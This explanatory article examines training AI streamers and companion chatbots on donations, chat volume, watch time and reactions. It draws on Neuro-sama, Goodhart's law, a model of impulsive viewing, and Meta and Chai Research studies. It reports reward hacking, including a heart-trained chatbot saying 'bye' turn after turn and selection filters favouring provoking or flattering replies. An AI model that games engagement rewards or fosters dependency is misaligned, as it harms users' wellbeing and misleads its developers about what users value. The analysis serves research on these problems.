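# Training AI entertainers and companions on live audience reward signals

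## AI performers, AI companions and learning from reward

AI entertainers are AI systems that perform for many people at once. The best known are animated streamers that play games, sing and talk with viewers on sites such as Twitch. The avatars that sell goods by live video on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao are a simpler example. AI companions are chatbots that people use for a continuing, one-to-one personal relationship. Both produce a constant record of how people respond, in money given, messages sent, minutes watched and conversations resumed, and their operators can use that record to train the next version.

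Suppose a developer wants the next version of an AI streamer to earn more in donations. The developer logs everything the streamer says over a month, along with the money that arrives in the minute after each line, and trains the model to produce more of whatever donations followed. A month later, the developer repeats the process with new logs. The question here is whether training only for more donations would also produce a streamer that keeps viewers dependent, stages increasingly risky stunts or picks fights. The answer depends as much on what donations indicate as on machine learning.

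### Neuro-sama

The most popular AI streamer is Neuro-sama. A pseudonymous British programmer, Vedal, built the first version in 2018 to play the rhythm game osu!, and relaunched it on Twitch on 19 December 2022 as a VTuber, an animated character that performs in live video. A collection of AI models runs the character, in place of the human performer most VTubers have. *Even More Kawaii than Real-Person-Driven VTubers?* (Wei, He and Tyson, 2025) gave its following as 845,000 on Twitch and 753,000 on YouTube.

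Viewers pay through monthly subscriptions, for themselves or for one another, and through Bits, a Twitch currency for tips. In a record-breaking rush in January 2026, they bought 126,273 subscriptions and gave 1,194,921 Bits, according to The Daily Dot's *An AI-powered VTuber has become the top Twitch streamer*. Tubefilter (2026) reported over 160,000 active subscriptions to the channel as the rush ended on 5 January, while The Daily Dot reported 296,482 that month. On either count, the channel was well ahead of the human streamer Jynxzi, who had about 75,000.

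Free chat messages arrive far too fast for anyone to answer them all. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, logged 550,628 of them in 20.6 hours of ordinary broadcasts, more than seven a second. The system selects what to answer "within a limited window", as Vedal put it in Kotaku's *AI-Controlled VTuber Streams Games On Twitch, Denies Holocaust* (2023). A large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to continue text, then writes the reply. Filters screen it, and a text-to-speech program voices it.

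Paid messages are much harder to miss because the platform highlights or pins them. Ye and colleagues counted only 838 in the same broadcasts, about one for every 657 free ones. While Neuro-sama was talking about memory in general, a viewer sent a paid message with 500 Bits, asking, "What do you remember about me?" In response, the character began a new segment, asking viewers for their birthdays and making a show of remembering them.

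Here money changed the show without necessarily changing the model. A paid message is added to the text the model is continuing, just as a free one would be, and its influence fades as the conversation moves on. Training, by contrast, changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it replies to anything, so its effects carry over into every later broadcast.

### What is public about how Neuro-sama learns

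Jessa Lingel of the University of Pennsylvania and Wanyan Wu studied 15 months of the streams. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *What Makes an AI Livestreamer Seem Real?*, Lingel says that viewers' questions and the answers to them become part of the AI streamer's "learning dataset". She does not explain how this happens or cite a source, and she does not mention donations.

Vedal's own statements are less detailed, and the most informative date from early 2023. He told Kotaku that the system relies on a language model "trained on a large amount of text on the internet", and that the data it learns from is "manually curated" to reduce bias. In Vice's *This Virtual Twitch Streamer is Controlled Entirely By AI*, he described filters, human moderators and improvements that he usually made before going live each day. A month later he told Kotaku that, apart from singing, he could control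 what the character said on stream only by cancelling a line. He declined to give more detail.

These accounts are partly consistent. If Vedal curates training data by hand, some of it may well come from past streams, in which case the chat does influence the weights through his selection. But he does not say so in these interviews. *Neuro-sama*, a set of technical notes from 2026, describes a process in which Vedal selects from stream transcripts, retrains the model between broadcasts and deploys the result. The notes attribute this to him without linking to his statements, so it is unconfirmed. Even if it is right, the model would learn by imitating the examples Vedal kept, not by maximising a score. None of these sources reports that donations update the weights.

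The character's behaviour doesn't show how it was trained, either. The fan-run Virtual YouTuber Wiki lists begging for donations among its habits, along with complaining when they are small. Training on donations could produce this behaviour, but a language model playing a streamer could also pick it up from internet text about human streamers, who beg for donations too, without any reward. *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot* (Hu and Freeman, 2026) quotes a viewer who believes that "Neuro has been maximized for content", but this is a fan's theory, and the viewer could not see how Vedal trains the system.

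Other AI streams are not always easier for outsiders to assess. In September 2026, the human streamer N3on announced that an AI version of himself would stream nonstop on the site Kick, then responded to the backlash by saying that it was "not AI" (Ocho, 2026, *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself*).

Neuro-sama's audience does have some influence on later versions, through Vedal. Viewers suggest improvements during developer streams, in which he works on the system in public. After a first stream of reactions to videos proved popular, he told Kotaku that he planned to let the chat propose videos. Wei and colleagues found that fans' own stories about the character also shape its persona, which can end up far from the original settings. A developer who adjusts the show according to what pleases the audience is doing by hand a little of what reward training would do automatically,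 but he can notice why something was popular and decide against it.

### Companions

Hu and Freeman contrast AI streamers, which perform in public and in real time, with chatbots such as Replika, which hold private one-on-one conversations with users. Users' relationships with chatbots can go well beyond fandom. In *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, Reissman describes people who tell chatbots that they love them and consider them friends, partners, or even spouses.

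Companion apps also make money differently from AI performers. Replika, for example, is free to start and sells a subscription that unlocks more features. A donation can be tied, at least roughly, to a moment in a show, but a subscription may renew or lapse months after the conversations that decided it. In the meantime, the company has to go by things it can count daily: messages, minutes, and retention, which is the share of users who come back after a given number of days. Privacy also removes a check, because a companion's bad line may reach only the user it was written for, whereas thousands of people hear a streamer's bad line and some of them will post the clip.

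### Reward, and where it comes from

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores given to its own replies. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose what to say, gives each possible reply a probability. Each reply it produces receives a reward, which is a single number, and training shifts the policy so that replies with higher rewards become more likely.

Suppose a viewer named Sam has just donated, and the streamer has two possible replies. Reply A is "Thank you, Sam." Reply B is "Thank you, Sam. Ten dollars more and I'll sing." The policy picks A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. The reward is the money that arrives in the next minute, which averages $2 after A and $5 after B. The expected reward is

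0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = $2.90.

A standard update rule, the policy gradient, raises or lowers the internal score behind each reply in proportion to the reply's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. For B this is 0.3 × (5 − 2.90) = 0.63, and for A it is 0.7 × (2 − 2.90) = −0.63. With a step size of 0.5, one update raises B's probability from 30 to about 45 per cent and the expected reward to about $3.34. Enough further updates make B nearly certain. A real model has countless possible replies, all produced by the same weights, so an update that favours B also favours similar replies, such as requests for money made to other viewers.

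The calculation doesn't depend on why Sam gave the five dollars. Sam may have wanted a song, or may have felt awkward about refusing in front of several thousand people.

For general-purpose chatbots the usual source of reward has been a panel of paid raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the model writes two replies to the same prompt and a rater marks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score r. They typically fit the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is

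1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A lead of one point therefore means the reward model predicts that raters will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Developers then train the chatbot to earn high predicted scores, which the reward model can produce instantly for any reply, including those no human has read. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the original chatbot model, because the reward model's scores are less reliable for text unlike its training data.

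A developer could build a reward model from an audience in much the same way, by training it to predict the donation, or the length of the conversation, that follows a given reply. A model that predicts payments would be useful because it would score every line, including those that draw no payment. The logs of Ye and colleagues contain 838 paid messages, about 41 an hour, so most of what the streamer says has no payment attached to it.

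### Paid raters and live audiences

The two sources of reward look interchangeable in the mathematics. They are quite different as sources of judgement.

The company chooses its raters, gives them written guidelines (for example, to reward accuracy and certain refusals but not flattery) and can check their answers against each other. Raters make mistakes and have their own tastes, but they have no particular reason to want the conversation to continue. An audience, by contrast, consists of people who liked the last version enough to return. Those it bored or upset drop out of the data unless they stay to complain. Among those who remain, the few who pay count the most if money is the reward.

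Raters also see both replies on the screen and can judge which is better. A viewer hears only one reply and doesn't mark it good or bad. The viewer laughs, types, pays or leaves, and somebody has to decide afterwards which of those reactions were about the reply. But only the audience knows whether the joke was funny on the night or whether the advice helped, which is a real argument for learning from users.

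Raters, audiences and companion users also want different things. Raters are meant to want whatever the guidelines describe. Of the 334 Neuro-sama fans whom Ye and colleagues surveyed, 90 per cent said that an unpredictable, surprising atmosphere had been important or very important in first attracting them. That is reasonable to want from a comedian, but it would not belong in the guidelines for a medical chatbot. One viewer quoted by Hu and Freeman saw a possible risk, writing that AI streamers' sense of right and wrong rests on "what would be funny to twitch chat". A companion's user may want comfort at two in the morning and may also, on reflection, want to be asleep, but the message log reflects only the wish for comfort.

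### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A donation in this setting is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about, which here might be that viewers had a good evening. Proxies are unavoidable and often work well enough when nobody optimizes for them. If a developer only watches the donations, a night with high donations was probably a good night for viewers. Donations can become a less reliable measure once the AI is trained to increase them. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The general form, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Good jokes raise donations, but so do pleading, guilt and rivalry between donors, and training increases whichever of these brings in the most money per attempt,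 whether or not it was common in the original data. Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward goes up without an increase in what it was meant to measure.

For entertainers and companions, the main suspected outcomes of this kind are dependency, escalation and outrage content. Dependency means that a person keeps relying on a system and finds it hard to cut back, even though this reliance harms or displaces other parts of their life. Escalation means that a performer does more intense, risky or expensive things over time to keep getting the same response. Outrage content gets a response by provoking moral anger at a person or group.

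## What donations, chat volume and watch time measure

Training on an audience signal could favour better jokes or more quarrels, depending on what, besides enjoyment, increases donations, chat messages and minutes watched.

### Donations

A donation record shows who paid, how much and when, and usually includes a message. A paid message on YouTube, called a Superchat, costs between $1 and $500 and stays highlighted longer the more the viewer pays. Twitch's Bits cost about a cent each.

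Few viewers pay. Zhao, Diep and colleagues (2025), in *Who Reaps All the Superchats?*, examined more than a million hours of streams by 1,923 VTubers, nearly all of whom have human performers. Of the 6.75 million people who wrote in the chats, about 8 per cent ever sent a Superchat. On the median channel, 5 per cent of chatters did, as did 14 per cent of loyal viewers and 22 per cent of paying members. The data leave out viewers who never chatted, so the share of the whole audience could be much lower. In the Neuro-sama broadcasts that Ye and colleagues logged, 1.59 per cent of chatters paid for a message, compared with 1.18 and 0.83 per cent for two comparable human VTubers. These figures are probably lower than those in the larger study because they cover only about 20 hours of each streamer, not several years.

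Payers also give unequal amounts. Zhao and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gives the same amount and approaches 1 when one person gives everything. If nine donors give $5 each and a tenth gives $155, the coefficient is about 0.68. Most channels in the study had a coefficient of around 0.6 or above, and those with many payers levelled off at 0.8 to 0.9. Individual payments were mostly between $1 and $10. Loyal viewers and members gave more in total mainly because they paid more often, so the typical big donor pays repeatedly. Ye and colleagues report a much lower coefficient, 0.24, for Neuro-sama, but theirs compares total income across eight broadcasts, which can be similar even if the same few people give most of the money each time.

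Ye and colleagues surveyed Neuro-sama fans and found that 42 per cent had paid. Among those, 81 per cent said they were expressing affection for the character and 77 per cent that they were supporting Vedal and his work. Neither motive has much to do with any particular line. Payments also cluster around special events. Zhao and colleagues found that payments to human VTubers spiked at birthday concerts and at parties to reveal a new avatar. Wei and colleagues report that Neuro-sama's channel reached 84,904 gifted subscriptions on 1 January 2025, during a subathon (a marathon stream that viewers prolong by subscribing). A system trained on that night's payments might learn to overvalue whatever it was saying at the time.

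Viewers also seem to use paid messages differently with AI performers than with human ones. Ye and colleagues had a language model classify each paid message, using the half-minute of video on either side of it. In 85 per cent of the messages sent to Neuro-sama, viewers tried to steer the show by asking a question or giving an instruction, whereas in more than half of those sent to the human VTubers, they reacted to something the performer had already said or done. If most of the money is paid to influence an AI's next line, donations are a poor measure of what viewers thought of the previous one. A reward based on the donations that follow a line would partly favour lines that make people want to interrupt.

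Viewers also influence one another. Twitch distributes most gifted subscriptions roughly at random among people in the chat. *The Spread of Virtual Gifting in Live Streaming* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) used this as a natural experiment, comparing 6,130 recipients with 255,943 people chatting at about the same time who received nothing. Receiving a gift multiplied the odds of later giving one by 2.7, though from a very low base of about three in a thousand. The effect was weaker when the giver gave often. Only about 2 per cent of gifts were anonymous, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that people give partly for recognition. One gift can therefore lead to others without the streamer doing anything, yet in a simple log all of them would be attributed to the streamer.

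### Chat volume

Chat messages are far more plentiful than donations and arrive within seconds. But most of a Twitch audience watches without writing anything, and small channels may get no messages. Kim and colleagues began with a random sample of 18,657 English-language streams, of which about 18 per cent had no messages.

Not all chat messages come from viewers. In the 8,068 busier streams that Kim and colleagues kept, moderators and bots wrote 19 per cent of some 11.3 million messages. Some bots remind people about upcoming events, and others thank donors. On a channel with a bot that thanks donors, every donation also raises the message count, so the two signals are not independent evidence that people liked something.

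Counting messages also leaves out what people write. Ye and colleagues found that questions and commands were the largest category of messages in Neuro-sama's chat, at 26 per cent, slightly ahead of simple reactions such as "lol". A viewer may ask a question out of fascination or because the last answer made no sense. Insults count as much as encouragement, and a frozen screen can fill a chat as quickly as a joke. A developer could have a language model score the messages for sentiment, but the scores would need to allow for regular viewers who insult streamers affectionately.

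### Watch time

Watch time covers more of the audience than donations or chat volume, because the platform can record when each viewer arrives and leaves, including those who never type or pay. It doesn't show how viewers respond in between. A viewer who is laughing, one who is waiting for a promised song and one who has gone to make dinner all add watch time at the same rate. Departure times are more informative, but viewers may leave because they are bored or because it is late.

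Several things can lengthen a session without improving it. Autoplay starts the next video before the viewer has decided to watch it, a performer can put off the event that people came for, and some viewers leave a stream on for background noise. The equivalent measure for an AI companion is conversation length, which grows when the user enjoys talking to the chatbot, but also when the chatbot takes many more messages than it needs to deal with something.

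### Which remark earned the money?

In machine learning, credit assignment means working out how much of a later reward each action deserves. This is unusually difficult in a stream. Suppose a joke brings in $2 at once and another $10 two minutes later, when viewers have finished typing their messages. By then the streamer is begging for money, which would have brought in only $1 by itself. A developer who credits each line with the donations made in the same minute will record $2 for the joke and $11 for the begging, although the joke actually earned $12 and the begging $1.

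*Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2019) puts the problem in general form. A "bandit" here is a learner that repeatedly chooses among fixed options whose average rewards it does not know. The reward for each choice arrives in pieces over several steps, and the learner sees only the total,

X(t) = R₀(t) + R₁(t − 1) + R₂(t − 2) + …,

where R₁(t − 1), for example, is the money arriving now because of the choice one step ago. Nothing in the total indicates which piece came from which choice.

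*Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a version of this problem in which each reward arrives whole but late, mixed in with others. It proves that a learner that knows the average delay, or a bound on it, need lose only a limited amount of extra reward compared with one that can see where each reward came from. But the learner in the paper can try the same few options repeatedly. A streamer can't repeat a joke hundreds of times to measure its value, because the audience would soon respond differently.

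Everyone watching a stream also sees the same show. A remark may delight some viewers and annoy others, and the log doesn't show how the same viewers would have responded to a different one. A companion app can compare two versions of a chatbot over the same week by giving each to half its users. A stream's developer can compare one hour with another, but the game, the guests and the time of day will usually have changed as well.

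*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes an early experiment that ran into several of these difficulties. From May to October 2000, people in a text-based online community called LambdaMOO trained a software agent, also named Cobot, by rewarding and punishing it. Every few minutes, on average, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users or starting a word game. It credited any feedback to the latest of these actions. Cobot also had an older set of replies that were not part of the training, and users sometimes rewarded those instead, which added noise.

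Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every twenty actions. These came from 254 people, of whom 218 gave 20 or fewer. One person gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total. Isbell and colleagues had expected something like this, so to keep a few enthusiasts from dominating Cobot's behaviour, they trained a separate policy for each user and had Cobot act on a mixture of the policies of whoever was present. The policy for its most active trainer chose roll calls 99 per cent of the time, and Cobot's behaviour shifted towards roll calls when that person came in.

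Cobot's average reward fell during the experiment, even though it was learning what its keenest trainers wanted. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations, that people grew tired of things they had once liked and that satisfied people stopped giving feedback. Either could happen with donations, so a fall in income wouldn't prove that a streamer had become worse. The comparison is imperfect, because Cobot's users knew they were training it and paid nothing to do so, while someone who tips an AI streamer may not intend to train it.

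A reward in dollars doesn't keep each viewer's preferences apart, as Cobot's separate policies did. A gift of $120 counts as much as 24 gifts of $5, so training will favour whatever the AI did just before the large gift, even if everyone else in the audience disliked it.

### A calm hour and a feud hour

In this example, an imaginary AI streamer plays a game and chats for an hour, then picks a fight with a rival in the second hour. All the figures are invented.

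| | Calm hour | Feud hour |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers throughout | 1,000 | 800 |
| Watch time, in viewer-hours | 1,000 | 800 |
| Chat messages | 200 | 900 |
| Donations | $100 from 20 people | $300, of which $240 from two people |

By watch time the calm hour was better. By chat volume and donations the feud was, and a system trained on either would learn to pick more fights. (Whether anger really does raise engagement is an empirical matter, which this example simply assumes.)

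A developer might hope to get round the conflict by adding the signals together. Suppose the reward is one point per viewer-hour, 0.1 per message and 0.5 per dollar. The calm hour then scores 1,000 + 20 + 50 = 1,070 and the feud hour 800 + 90 + 150 = 1,040, so the calm hour wins. If a dollar is worth one point instead, the scores are 1,120 and 1,190, and the feud wins. More generally, with one point per viewer-hour, c points per message and d per dollar, the feud comes out ahead whenever

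700c + 200d > 200.

The developer has to choose c and d, because the logs don't determine what they should be. These weights reflect how much the developer values donations and chat relative to watch time, and a small change in them can reverse what the streamer learns.

How the developer counts large donations matters just as much. Suppose the developer counts at most $10 from each person, and only the two big donors in the feud hour gave more than that. The counted total for that hour falls from $300 to $80. If everyone in the calm hour gave $5, its total stays at $100, so the calm hour now scores higher on donations too.

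The calm hour was not necessarily the better one. The feud may have been a performance that most people enjoyed, and the 200 missing viewers may have had other plans. Zhao and colleagues found bursts of paid messages during conflicts and discussions, when people paid to make themselves heard, but also during greetings. They said that most Superchats marked memorable, funny or touching moments.

### The case for trusting engagement

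Engagement is arguably good evidence of value, especially in entertainment. Nobody has to watch a stream, and thousands of others are a click away, so if people stay for three hours, the natural explanation is that they like it. Holding attention is also most of an entertainer's job, which isn't true of a tax adviser's. The argument relies on what economists call revealed preference, the principle that people's choices show what they want. A developer who discounts those choices has to claim to know better than the viewers what is good for them.

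Some evidence suggests that systems that learn from behaviour can learn something about what people value. In a survey by Ye and colleagues, 98 per cent of fans said that Neuro-sama's streams gave them comfort, though the respondents came from fan groups, which people who disliked the streams were unlikely to join. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues on personalised product rankings. Compared with showing everyone the same list of bestsellers, personalisation benefited consumers substantially, though unevenly.

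People sometimes do things they would rather not do, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. A host who goes by the guest's behaviour will refill the bowl, though the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take it away.

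### When impulse and judgement disagree

Kleinberg and colleagues model this mathematically. A user sees a series of items, which for a stream might be short segments. The user's impulsive "system 1" responds only to the current item. If the item appeals to system 1, the user continues to the next one automatically. Otherwise, the user's deliberate "system 2" looks ahead and decides whether to continue by weighing the show against other uses of the time. System 2 also decides whether to start watching.

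The outcome depends on four quantities. Each segment is worth v on average while the viewer still wants to watch, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W. After each segment, q is the probability that the viewer, on reflection, wants more. The probability that the segment leads the viewer to watch the next one on impulse is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

A session then has two phases. In the first the viewer wants to be there. It lasts 1/(1 − q) segments on average, each with a net gain of v − W. In the second the viewer has had enough but system 1 keeps going, for p/(1 − p) segments on average, each with a loss of W. So, for anyone who chooses to watch at all,

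expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the second figure would be negative, the considered self does not start a session, and both figures are zero. When p = 0, only the first phase exists, and revealed preference works because greater interest (a higher q) makes sessions both longer and more valuable.

Now take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, again invented, and make the show more moreish while changing nothing else.

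| Moreishness, p | Expected segments watched | Net value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the viewer stays away) | 0 |

As moreishness increases in the model, watch time nearly triples while the value to the viewer falls by nine tenths. The viewer then quits altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises watch time leaves the viewer with zero net value.

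If p were 0 and q were about 0.93, the average session would also be 14 segments long, but it would be worth 28 to the viewer instead of 1. Even a well-meaning developer couldn't tell these two shows apart from session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay.

They accept that moreish content can be good. A cliffhanger, for example, may make a show both harder to leave and more fun. In such cases, value rises with moreishness up to a point and then declines. They also show that maximising engagement is nearly optimal if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. When the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. An instructional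 series that spreads five minutes of advice over an hour would be an example of the second, as would a companion that is a little less helpful in each reply.

### How much the model shows

The model makes strong assumptions. It treats items as independent draws from a fixed distribution, whereas a stream has running jokes and a story. It assumes that users can accurately predict what a visit will be worth to them. It also assumes that viewers get nothing from the remaining segments once their considered self has had enough, which seems too severe for someone who stays up an hour late and enjoys it. Finally, Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the considered self's preferences are the real ones. A defender of revealed preference could reply that people's plans are not always wiser than their impulses, and that some people plan too little fun.

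In this model, sessions can be long whether viewers of AI streamers value what they watch or are watching against their better judgement. A developer who wants to use watch time as a reward therefore needs some other reason to think the content is not very moreish. Asking users is one way to find out.

Dissatisfied viewers may have to leave often before a system learns to do better. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) examines this in a related model. In one example, a person wants calm music while working, on a service that autoplays songs and profits from longer listening. If livelier music keeps the person listening longer, and the person always uses the service regardless, the algorithm has no incentive to switch to calm music. To change that, the listener has to decline to use the service often enough to make the livelier music unprofitable, which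 means giving up some listening. The same analysis covers a therapy chatbot, where the user deliberately opens a conversation but impulse governs how long it lasts.

Return visits are somewhat better evidence of value than long ones. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the considered self decides whether to come at all, and they suggest that platforms look at how many people use a service as well as how long each session lasts. But viewers return as long as the net value is above zero. In the table, they would still come back at p = 0.9, for a tenth of what the show was originally worth to them, and retention would look healthy until shortly before they left. Kleinberg and colleagues also distinguish moreishness from addiction, which their model leaves out. In addiction, past use changes what a person gets from using the thing again or from going without it. If someone opens an AI companion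 out of habit twenty times a day, even the decision to start may not be a considered one.

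## How companies have used audience behaviour to train chatbots and live avatars

Companies have used conversation length, reactions and return visits to shape chatbots, although these are imperfect evidence of what users value. Such signals can affect a system in four ways.

The most direct is to make the signal, or a reward model's prediction of it, the reward in training.

Filtering uses the same kind of score to choose among texts the model has already written. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot drafts N replies and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Alternatively, the developer can train the next version to imitate the highest-scoring replies. Repeating this training enough times has much the same effect as rewarding the model directly.

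In version selection, the developer gives versions of the system to random groups of users (an A/B test) and keeps the one with the best figures. In the remaining method, human editing, people look at how the audience responded and rewrite the prompt, the model's standing instructions, without changing its weights.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) notes that platforms rarely disclose how they reward their models. This makes it hard to say how common each route is among companion apps, and the published cases may not be typical.

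### Optimising without a reward

Version selection and human editing can both optimise for a signal even if nobody computes a reward from it. Choosing between versions of a chatbot is similar to how dairy farmers have raised milk yields by choosing which cows to breed, without rewarding any cow for her milk.

Suppose a developer makes five versions of an AI streamer whose effects on watch time vary at random, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping the winner raises watch time by about 2.3 per cent. Eight such rounds, each starting from the last winner, raise it by about 20 per cent. Real tests are noisy, so the developer would sometimes pick the wrong version and gain less.

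Selection also increases whatever tends to accompany the signal. If r is the correlation between flattery and watch time among the candidates, each round raises flattery by an average of

r × 1.16 standard deviations.

With r = 0.5, flattery increases by 0.58 standard deviations per round, even if nobody at the company has measured it or wants more of it. The calculation is the same if an editor compares five prompts written by hand and keeps whichever produces the best figures.

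Both routes are slow. A week-long test of two versions yields one comparison, while a reward model can score millions of replies in that time. Their slowness makes both routes less likely to find an odd phrase that exploits an error in a reward model, but they rely on figures from real users. Automation can speed them up. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes changes to recommendation systems and refines them over several rounds of live tests, each on 10 per cent of production traffic.

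### Hearts as a reward

Meta has tested rewarding its general-purpose chatbot, Meta AI, directly for users' reactions. Users could press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they did for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts and used it to train new versions of the chatbot. Every version's reward weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, both scored by reward models trained on annotators' judgements. The weight on hearts was zero for the baseline, 0.1 for a moderate version and 0.3 for an aggressive one.

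In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate version received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive one 28 per cent more, or about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Average helpfulness scores fell by 4 per cent for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the aggressive one.

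The replies became more cheerful, and the share containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent in the baseline to 2.8 per cent in the aggressive version. In one conversation, the aggressive version said "bye" turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The training therefore favoured goodbyes whether or not the user was ready to leave.

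This is reward hacking, but not the kind that keeps people online. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A reward for continuing the conversation would presumably have led to more questions, so a chatbot's behaviour depends heavily on which signal the company chooses.

Han's team also checked the reward model against live tests of ten other versions of the chatbot. The model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that those versions produced. The team suggests using the scores, alongside other checks, to block releases that would earn fewer hearts. Developers would then be selecting versions by a predicted audience signal, before any of the audience had seen them.

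### Chai Research and the continuing conversation

An earlier and simpler case comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make these chatbots more engaging without paying annotators. They used GPT-J 6B, an open model with six billion parameters, small by current standards. They had fine-tuned it on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland.

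They labelled each past reply by what the user did afterwards. In the simplest scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages. If a conversation contained ten replies and K was 2, the first eight counted as engaging and the last two did not, regardless of their content. They trained a reward model, much smaller than the chatbot, to predict this label. The chatbot then drafted four replies to every message, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted score.

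The chatbot's own weights never changed, which limits how much its behaviour can change. Picking from four independent drafts can make any particular reply at most four times as common as it was, a limit that direct training doesn't have. Choosing from 16 drafts instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14 per cent, but the team stayed with four because drafting more replies costs more and even one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3 per cent.

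The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 70 per cent in average conversation length and more than 30 per cent in user retention. The largest increase in length in the results section is about 54 per cent, which includes the benefit of switching to a differently tuned chatbot. The paper reads like an unfinished draft, with "X" in place of some of the numbers.

The retention result comes from a 30-day test on groups of at least 10,000 new users. The test compared three labels with a baseline that had no reward model.

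| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative increases, so a rise of 30 per cent would mean 13 users remaining where there had been 10. The label that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that long sessions and return visits measure different things. Asking for another reply at least shows that the user disliked the last one, but people may continue a conversation for many reasons.

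Irvine's team did not report what kinds of reply the filter favoured. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, an older Meta chatbot. They generated 20 candidate replies at a time and kept the one that a classifier scored highest. When the classifier predicted whether the user would reply, the share of controversial replies rose from 17 to 24.5 per cent and the share of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 per cent. Human judges did not prefer the selected replies to the baseline.

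A classifier that looked for a joyful response of at least five words halved the share of controversial replies, to 8.5 per cent, and judges preferred its choices. Pang and colleagues suggest that the first filter may have favoured replies that provoked people into answering. They tested the replies offline, so they could not see whether real users would have stayed longer.

### Meta's engagement flywheel

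Meta later built a much larger programme around its AI characters, which people can create, share and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind them. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025. The stated goal was to improve engagement.

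Developers cannot calculate how a small change to a model's weights would alter how many days people use it, so the team used reward models to estimate which changes would increase engagement. In each cycle, they sampled recent conversations, showed trained annotators pairs of possible replies and asked which was more engaging. They trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to provide the main reward for reinforcement learning.

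The annotators judged engagement rather than general quality, and their choices were hard to predict. By the end of 2024, the reward model matched their choices on about 75 per cent of pairs from existing conversations and 65 per cent of pairs from live chats, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The team also used separate models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used their scores to help choose which replies the next version should imitate. To select between versions, the team gave the new one to about 10 per cent of users for seven days, while a control group of similar size kept the old one.

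The team tracked two measures. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test, such as days, in which a user engaged at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement, for example messages sent, among those who engaged at least once:

breadth = average over all users of (active periods ÷ periods in the test)

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users who engaged.

Depth can rise without anyone using the product more. If five people send 2 messages each and five others send 20 each, depth is 11. If the five light users then leave, depth rises to 20. Breadth would fall in that case, which is a good reason to report both.

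The table shows the results for the eight public versions. The win rate is the share of prompts for which the reward model rated the new version's reply above the old one's, so 50 per cent means no predicted difference.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
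| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
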